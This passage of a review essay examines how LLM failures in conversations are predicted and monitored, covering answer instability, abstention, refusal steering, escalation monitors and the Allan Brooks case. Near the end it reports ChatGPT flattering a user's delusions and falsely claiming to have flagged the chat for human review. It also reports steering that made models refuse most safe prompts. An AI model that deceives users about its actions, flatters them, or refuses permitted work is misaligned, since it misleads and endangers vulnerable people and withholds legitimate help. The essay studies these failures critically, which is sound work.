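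The paper's most surprising claim is that a larger total change over a conversation protects the model, as if models that survive many shifts have adapted to them. A simpler explanation is that the total can only grow as a conversation goes on. If the researchers added up the changes only until the model failed, longer conversations would have higher totals whether or not the changes helped. The paper also contradicts its claim elsewhere by describing the quarter of conversations with the highest totals as high-risk, with a median survival of 4.2 rounds, compared with at least 7.8 for the low-risk group.

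The researchers then turned their predictions into a monitor. After each round, it computes the probability of failure within the next two:

risk = 1 − S(t + 2) / S(t)

If a model has a 60% chance of surviving past round 3 and a 45% chance of surviving past round 5, its risk of failing by round 5 once it has survived round 3 is 1 − 0.45/0.60, or 25%. The monitor raises an alarm when this risk crosses a threshold.

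In the test, the monitor raised an alarm before the first wrong answer in 76% of the conversations that failed, with a median lead of two rounds, and raised one in 19% of the conversations that stayed correct. For a simpler monitor that tracked only changes in the messages, these rates were 62% and 32%. But 88 of the 140 test conversations failed, a far higher share than in normal use. If 5% of conversations failed and the monitor's alarm rates stayed the same, only about 17% of its alarms would be correct.

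The number 140 is puzzling. The data cover 36,951 turns in conversations of at most nine answers, so there must be more than 4,000 conversations, and the fifth that the researchers set aside for testing should contain over 800. The paper doesn't explain the difference. It also doesn't compare the monitor with one that always raises an alarm at a fixed round, such as the third, so it's unclear how much the monitor's warnings depend on what happens in the conversation and how much on how many rounds have passed.

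### Answers that change back and forth

Survival analysis ends at the first wrong answer, but a model that abandons a correct answer may return to it when the user asks again. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) asked models a question and then sent the same follow-up nine times ("Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong").

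On mathematics questions, the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 40.7% to as low as 30.1% when the follow-up was "Think again". When the researchers repeated questions without a follow-up, accuracy varied by less than three points. In another experiment, they also reworded the question in each follow-up. After five rounds of "You are wrong", Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy on mathematics fell from 80.4% to 50.0%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 84.1%, though on a different set of questions.

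He and colleagues describe these changes with a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. An answer is either right or wrong. Let p be the probability that a right answer becomes wrong in the next round, and q the probability that a wrong one becomes right. If the accuracy now is a, the accuracy in the next round is

a × (1 − p) + (1 − a) × q

With p = 10%, q = 5% and a starting accuracy of 41%, the next value is 0.41 × 0.90 + 0.59 × 0.05, or about 40%. Accuracy keeps falling until as many answers become right in each round as become wrong. This happens at

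long-run accuracy = q / (p + q)

which is 0.05/0.15, or about 33%. The starting accuracy doesn't appear in this formula, so repeated questioning can also raise a score. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-4.1-nano started at about 10% and gained roughly two points. The researchers suggest that random switching may explain the gain. A model that guessed at random among five options would settle at 20%, even if it began with every answer wrong.

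The chain followed the real results fairly well. After nine rounds of "Think again", its prediction was off by 0.4 points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.8 points for Gemini. The Gemini error is more than a third of the drop the chain was supposed to predict.

The chain's long-run forecasts are less certain. Under "Are you sure?", it predicts that Gemini's accuracy will settle at 25.8%, the largest fall of the three follow-ups. But in the nine rounds observed, this follow-up did the least harm, and accuracy never went below 36.4%. The forecast depends on the two probabilities staying the same long after the experiment ended. They may well change, because some right answers are firm and others are close to guesses, a difference the chain does not model. Once the guesses have changed, the remaining right answers may be less likely to change.

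For the same reason, the chain can forecast accuracy over many conversations but can't identify which right answer is about to change. To predict individual changes, He and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. They used equal numbers of changed and unchanged answers, so guessing would score 0.50. The probes reached 0.89 by the third layer for "Think again" but never exceeded 0.58 for "You are wrong". (The paper calls these numbers predicted probabilities in one place but describes measuring accuracy in another.) The probes predict any change of answer, including from wrong to right, so a high output suggests that the answer will change, but not necessarily to a wrong one.

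Few people would type "Think again" nine times in a row, as He and colleagues acknowledge. A real user who doubts an answer will often give a reason or add a detail, and the model may then be right to change its answer.

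## What should a system do with a warning?

A warning helps only if the system acts on it. The system might ask the user a question, look something up, pass the conversation to a stronger model or refuse to answer, and it will sometimes do so when the original reply was fine. The best response depends on how likely the warning is to be correct, and on how bad it would be to act on a false warning or ignore a correct one.

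### When an alarm is worth acting on

Let p be the probability that a reply is bad, E the cost of letting a bad reply through, and I the cost of intervening. Doing nothing costs p × E on average. If intervening always prevents the error, it is the better choice when

p × E > I, or p > I / E

If it prevents only a share r of the errors, the condition becomes p × r × E > I. The grading penalty that Kalai and colleagues proposed creates the same kind of threshold, with losses measured in points.

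A hypothetical monitor checks 10,000 replies, of which 200 (2%) are bad. It catches 80% of the bad replies, or 160, and raises false alarms on 5% of the 9,800 good ones, or 490. Of the 650 alarms, 160 are correct, so p, the probability that a reply is bad, is about 0.25 after an alarm. The monitor misses the other 40 bad replies, so they reach the user however the system responds to alarms.

If a bad reply wastes ten minutes of the user's time, the expected loss per alarm is about two and a half minutes. A clarifying question that takes one minute and prevents the error is therefore worth asking. Over all 650 alarms, the questions take 650 minutes and save 1,600. If the system instead refuses and each refusal sends the user elsewhere for five minutes, the refusals take 3,250 minutes and save the same 1,600. With this monitor, refusing makes sense only if an error is worse than losing about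 20 minutes, as a wrong dose of medicine easily could be.

A system can use a monitor's calibrated probabilities to choose among several responses. Say an error wastes an hour, a question takes one minute and prevents 60% of errors, and a refusal wastes five minutes and prevents all of them. If p is the probability of an error, the expected time lost in minutes is 60p for doing nothing, 1 + 24p for asking and 5 for refusing. To minimize that loss, the system should do nothing when p is below 2.8%, ask when p is between 2.8% and 16.7%, and refuse when p is higher.

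Poor calibration can therefore lead to the wrong response even if the monitor ranks replies well. The monitor in this report's first worked example gave a score of 0.2 to everyday replies that failed only 1.3% of the time. A system that treated this score as a 20% chance of failure would refuse, even though the best response is to do nothing.

### Errors and unanswered questions

A model that declines more often makes fewer errors but also gives fewer correct answers. Both effects were large in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), where researchers steered the activations of Gemma 3 27B towards low or high confidence while it answered multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. When steered furthest towards low confidence, the model answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. When steered furthest towards high confidence,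 it answered 93% and got 53.7% of those right. The table converts these figures into outcomes per 100 questions.

| Steering | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards low confidence | 19.8 | 13.7 | 66.5 |
| Towards high confidence | 49.9 | 43.1 | 7.0 |

The accuracy of the answers fell by only 5.5 percentage points, which the paper calls a small trade-off, but the number of wrong answers tripled. Of the 59.5 extra answers, about 30 were right and 29 were wrong, so they are worth having only if a wrong answer does no more harm than a right one does good. The cautious setting is also less impressive than its low error count suggests. It answered only a third of the questions, which should have raised accuracy far above 59% if the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well.

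The remaining errors are often ones a model makes with confidence. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) steered three models towards "unknown" on PopQA, a set of factual questions. Before steering, the models abstained on 57 to 78% of the questions and answered 11 to 21% correctly. The table shows how many percentage points steering added to the abstention rate.

| Model | Uncertain errors | Confident errors | Unwanted abstentions |
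|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | +44 | +5 | +7 |
| Qwen | +30 | +4 | +3 |
| Gemma | +18 | +2 | +1 |

Steering in a random direction raised abstention on uncertain errors by only 1 to 9 points, so the chosen direction mattered. But steering in the chosen direction had little effect on confident errors, which semantic entropy also misses.

The experiment also compared how well the warning and the remedy transfer between models. A probe from a different model kept 89 to 96% of the above-chance AUROC of the target's own probe, while a steering direction from a different model achieved only 30 to 79% of the gain in abstention. A developer may therefore be able to reuse a probe on a new model but still need a new steering direction.

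The number of abstentions counted depends on the scoring rule. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) reports that adding a direction for unknown entities to a model's activations raised abstentions from 132 to 316 out of 400 under a newer rule. An older rule, which looks for certain phrases, counted 369 in the same steered replies. The newer rule puts replies that mix an answer with expressions of doubt in a separate category. A reply that says "I'm not certain" and then names the wrong architect still gives the user a false name, so counting phrases can overstate the effect of steering.

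### What conformal abstention guarantees

Conformal methods, which Ashok and May adapted for their probes, can set the threshold for abstaining. The developer takes n questions with known answers and has the system answer only those where its confidence is above a threshold. Let k be the number it answers wrongly. The developer raises the threshold until

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the largest acceptable chance of a wrong answer. With 999 questions and α = 5%, k can be at most 49. A new question from the same source then has at most a 5% chance of receiving a wrong answer. As with conformal prediction, the new question is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, and at most 50 of them have wrong answers.

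The 5% error target is a share of all questions, including those the system declines. A system that answers 100 of 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong meets the target, although half of its answers are false. A system that never answers also meets it, so developers have to report the share of questions answered next to the guarantee.

The guarantee is also an average. A system could keep its error rate below 5% overall and still get 20% of tax law questions wrong, if few people ask them. The guarantee assumes that new questions resemble the old ones, which is false when users bring harder questions to a better model. Messages within a conversation fit this assumption even less well, because each depends on the ones before it. A developer could treat each whole conversation as one case instead, but would then need hundreds of conversations that someone had checked for failures.

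### Steering only after a warning

Steering a model all the time is like treating every reply as if it had set off an alarm. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared strengthening a feature linked to refusal all the time with strengthening it only when a classifier had judged the prompt unsafe. MMLU tests general knowledge, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

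| Steering | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Always | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| Only on flagged prompts | 85.9% | 9.1% | 66.2% | 84.7% |

Steering only on flagged prompts gave most of the benefit and added about three refusals per 100 safe prompts. Steering all the time gained another 10 points on unsafe prompts, but it made the model refuse a further 59 in every 100 safe ones and cut its mathematics score by more than half. These tests used harmful requests, but constant steering towards "I don't know" carries a similar risk. *Dr. No* (2026), which studies abstention in models that also take images, warns that constant steering can bias a model towards refusing everything. One version of its method therefore adjusts the strength for each input, according to how active the model's abstention-related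 features already are.

In these experiments, steering makes a model decline. Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, tried to steer models towards the right answer instead. Their method, MERA, uses a linear probe at each layer to estimate the model's error, which they define as 1 minus the probability of the correct label. If the estimate w · h is above a threshold α, the method adds the smallest change that brings it down to α:

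v = ((α − w · h) / ‖w‖²) × w

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. If the estimate is already at or below α, the activations stay as they are. (The paper's compact version of the rule has "max" where it needs "min", which would steer only the activations that need no change.) The method resembles the activation capping that held models near their assistant character, but it limits predicted error.

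For example, suppose a layer has two activations, h = (0.5, 0.75), and the probe has weights w = (0.6, 0.8). The estimated error is 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, and the squared weights sum to 1. With α = 0.4, the change is −0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.3, −0.4). The new activations are (0.2, 0.35), which give an estimate of 0.12 + 0.28 = 0.4.

A lower estimate doesn't guarantee a better answer, since the change may fool the probe without fixing anything. Hedström and colleagues therefore test ten values of α on separate labelled questions and keep one only if accuracy rises by more than

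√(ln(2K/δ) / (2N))

where K is the number of values tried, N the number of questions and δ the accepted risk of being wrong. With K = 10, δ = 0.01 and 1,000 questions, accuracy has to rise by more than 6.2 percentage points. If no value passes, the method leaves the model alone. The paper calls this "abstention", but the model still answers.

This margin leaves out the uncertainty in the unsteered accuracy, which is estimated from the same questions. Including it with the same standard inequality would double the margin. The guarantee also depends on future questions coming from the same source, as with conformal abstention.

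The researchers tested six small models, with one to three billion weights, on five classification tasks, and read each model's answer in two ways. Of the 60 results, 24 improved, 34 stayed the same and 2 got slightly worse. Spam detection and simple yes-or-no questions accounted for 15 of the improvements, and the best result removed 87% of the errors. On exam questions from MMLU, only 3 of 24 results improved. The method usually left a result unchanged when it did not improve it. This is an advantage over the fixed-strength methods in the comparison, some of which cut accuracy to zero, but it also means that the method often doesn't help on harder questions.

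MERA's use in a chatbot is less certain. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) notes that MERA was designed for tasks with labelled answers and does not directly address open-ended text. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) applied MERA to toxic language and found that, for the same reduction in toxicity, it usually reduced the model's general ability more than the paper's own adaptive method did. On one model, Gemma 2 2B, the two methods were comparable when both used the same underlying steering technique.

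### Asking, looking up and trying again

Answering a clarifying question takes the user little effort, but the question helps only if the user has the missing information. A user planning a trip can supply a budget, for example, but not a stranger's birthday they are asking the model for. Models also tend to answer when they could ask, and telling GPT-4o in advance that it could ask barely helped on split requests. A monitor could prompt the model to ask at a high-risk turn, which may work better than a standing instruction.

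The natural response to a missing fact is to look it up. Supplying profiles that contained the facts worked well on Hu and colleagues' questions about scientists, but those profiles were known to be relevant. A real search may return the wrong page, and a model can still contradict a page it has been given. With token-level alarms for invented names and dates, the system could at least search for the flagged claims instead of checking every sentence.

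Trying again works when errors vary from one attempt to the next. If a model gives the right answer 70% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, the majority of three independent attempts is right 78.4% of the time:

3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 0.784

If the model is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right 21.6% of the time. Voting favors the most common answer, whether or not it is true. It also helps little if every attempt continues from the same bad conversation. Unlike resampling alone, restating the request in a new conversation removes the earlier wrong answers.

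Stopping the reply suits repetition loops, even when the alarm comes late. If a loop would run for thousands of tokens, an alarm 100 tokens after it starts still saves most of the computation and spares the user pages of repeated text. The system can then sample a new reply. A false alarm interrupts a sound reply, but this does less harm if the system keeps the text and lets the user continue it.

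### A small monitor that calls a larger model

A stronger model may succeed where the first one failed, but using it for every reply is expensive. *Detect, Explain, Escalate* (Ghassel, Li and Zhu, 2025) proposes using a small monitor to decide when to call it. The assistant, Llama 3.1 70B in the paper's cost calculation, drafts a reply. A monitor built on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B reads the conversation and the draft, and gives a verdict, a confidence score and an explanation in under half a second. If it predicts a breakdown with enough confidence, Llama 3.1 405B writes a new reply, and the monitor checks that too before the user sees anything.

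The researchers trained the monitor on English and Japanese conversations from the Dialogue Breakdown Detection Challenge, with reasoning written by a larger model. They also tested it on BETOLD, a collection of customer-service phone calls. A call counts as a failure if the customer hung up late in the call or the call went to a human agent.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | Trained monitor | Best large model |
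|---|---|---|---|
| English conversations | 73.2% | 81.5% | 85.5% |
| Japanese conversations | 65.0% | 67.9% | 89.0% |
| Phone calls | 60.2% | 67.2% | 77.7% |

The best large-model results on the first two tests come from only a tenth of the data, so the gaps are approximate.

About a third of the phone calls failed, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right about 67% of the time, the same as the trained one. The trained monitor is still more useful, because its accuracy and F1 scores imply that it caught about 74% of the failed calls, though it also raised an alarm on about 36% of the successful ones. In the English test, the same kind of calculation shows that breakdowns made up between 58 and 76% of the replies. Most of these conversations were with older, weaker systems, and a modern chatbot would produce far fewer breakdowns for the monitor to detect.

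Ghassel and colleagues estimate the cost of a 15-turn conversation at May 2025 cloud prices, assuming 10% of turns go to the largest model.

| System | Cost per conversation |
|---|---|
| 405B model for every turn | 4.61 cents |
| 70B model for every turn, no monitor | 1.38 cents |
| 70B model, monitor, and 405B model for 10% of turns | 2.13 cents |

The paper reports that the monitored system costs 54% less than using the largest model throughout. But it costs 54% more than using the 70B model alone, so a company that already uses the 70B model would be paying extra for better replies.

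The estimate leaves out some of the work. The 70B model has to draft a reply before the monitor can reject it, and the monitor then has to read the replacement. Including both steps reduces the saving to about 50%. False alarms matter more. If 10% of replies were bad and the monitor had the same catch and false-alarm rates as on the phone calls, it would escalate about 40% of replies, and the saving would fall to about 17%. A stricter confidence threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more breakdowns.

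The study tested only detection, so it did not measure r, the share of errors that the larger model would repair. Size alone is weak evidence that r is high. The 405B model was right 79 to 82% of the time when asked to detect breakdowns in the full English test, about as often as the small monitor.

### The Allan Brooks conversations

A good detector is useless if its warnings lead to no action. In May 2025, ChatGPT led Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and the fate of the world depended on him. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Brooks had no history of mental illness. The exchange lasted about 300 hours, and he stopped believing this after around three weeks with the help of another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

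Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, obtained the transcripts with Brooks's permission. According to his *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), when Brooks told ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI, it replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". It later claimed to have submitted several critical flags and said the conversation was marked for human review as a "high-severity incident". None of this was true, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't trigger a human review or check whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation.

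The false report was itself a harmful failure, because a user who believes help is coming has less reason to look for it. Brooks contacted OpenAI's support staff himself, described severe psychological effects and offered the transcripts. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. After he objected, a second gave general advice about hallucination.

Adler also checked whether software could have detected the problem. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had published classifiers for studying emotional well-being in ChatGPT conversations, and Adler ran some of them on the transcripts after the fact. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* describes one sample of 200 messages. According to Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed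 "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique.

These percentages show that tools OpenAI had already published responded strongly to the conversation. They don't give a false-alarm rate, because Adler applied the classifiers to a case he knew had gone badly. If the classifiers also found unwavering agreement in half of all harmless conversations, an alarm based on them would be of little use. The percentages also don't show when the flags began, which matters because an alarm in the first few days could have led to early intervention, but by the third week most of the harm had been done.

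The analysis can't show what OpenAI's live systems did. Nolan quotes Adler as saying that OpenAI had classifiers capable of detecting the excessive validation and that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". The transcripts support the claim that the classifiers could detect it. The claim that the signal was disconnected is an inference from how the conversation continued and how support staff replied. OpenAI had called the classifier project a first step and had not committed to using the tools in practice, so it may be that only outsiders computed the signal. The company might also have run other monitors that the transcripts don't reveal.

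Adler advises giving the chatbot an accurate list of its own features so that it can answer honestly about what it can report. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, a later commentary, summarizes his other suggestions, such as using classifiers to find problems, staffing support teams properly and nudging users towards new chats. Suggesting a new chat has little downside, so a system can do it even when the warning is weak. A new chat also removes the earlier agreement from the model's input, though stored memories could bring some of it back.

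### Sensitive conversations and human reviewers

OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT. The company said it had since improved replies to people in distress, directed users to professional help and encouraged breaks in long sessions. In September 2025, it also began routing sensitive conversations to reasoning models. This is the kind of escalation Ghassel and colleagues propose, with the user's distress as the trigger.

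The cost rule helps to explain the choice of response. According to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week and 0.15% express suicidal intent. Among a million users, 700 would show signs of psychosis or mania. A monitor that caught 80% of them and raised false alarms on 5% of the others would flag about 50,500 people, of whom only 560, or about 1 in 90, would be true cases. (The 80% and 5% are the invented rates from the earlier example, not OpenAI's.)

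For the other 89, a switch to a more careful model might mean a slower reply, but a call to the emergency services would be far worse. Human review falls somewhere in between. At ten minutes per flagged user, it would take about 8,400 hours a week for every million users, or 210 full-time reviewers. A company could use one monitor to choose the model and a second, stricter one to choose which conversations a person should read.

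One way to adjust how readily such a monitor acts is to change how many positive verdicts it requires. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) had a language model judge each conversation five times for signs of one-sided emotional attachment, then applied a tolerant, balanced or conservative threshold to the five verdicts. If each verdict had an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, acting on any one positive verdict would flag 41% of harmless conversations, while requiring all five would flag almost none. Verdicts from the same model tend to share mistakes, so the real difference would be smaller. The test used only 30 conversations, all written by Claude, which is too few to set a threshold for real users. The evaluator sometimes detected the problem from the user's first message.

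To judge whether routing works, we need to know what share of sensitive conversations it catches, what share of ordinary ones it redirects, and how much better the new replies are. OpenAI has published the share of replies that comply with its own "desired behavior". Georgetown Law (2025) objects that OpenAI doesn't explain in detail how it identified problematic exchanges, and that OpenAI warns its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. A higher compliance rate could therefore come from better replies or from a change in the measurement, and it would not measure how many people the router had missed.

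Better replies may also not be enough for some users. Haber, Ong and colleagues (2026) analyzed chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many went through repeated crises while messaging the chatbot. On the project's Stanford website, the researchers suggest that giving such users a crisis line's phone number may not be effective, and they raise the idea of having crisis responders review flagged chats. The participants came forward because they had been harmed, so their logs can't show how many other people a phone number helped. The logs do show that a system may have to respond to a second warning differently from the first.
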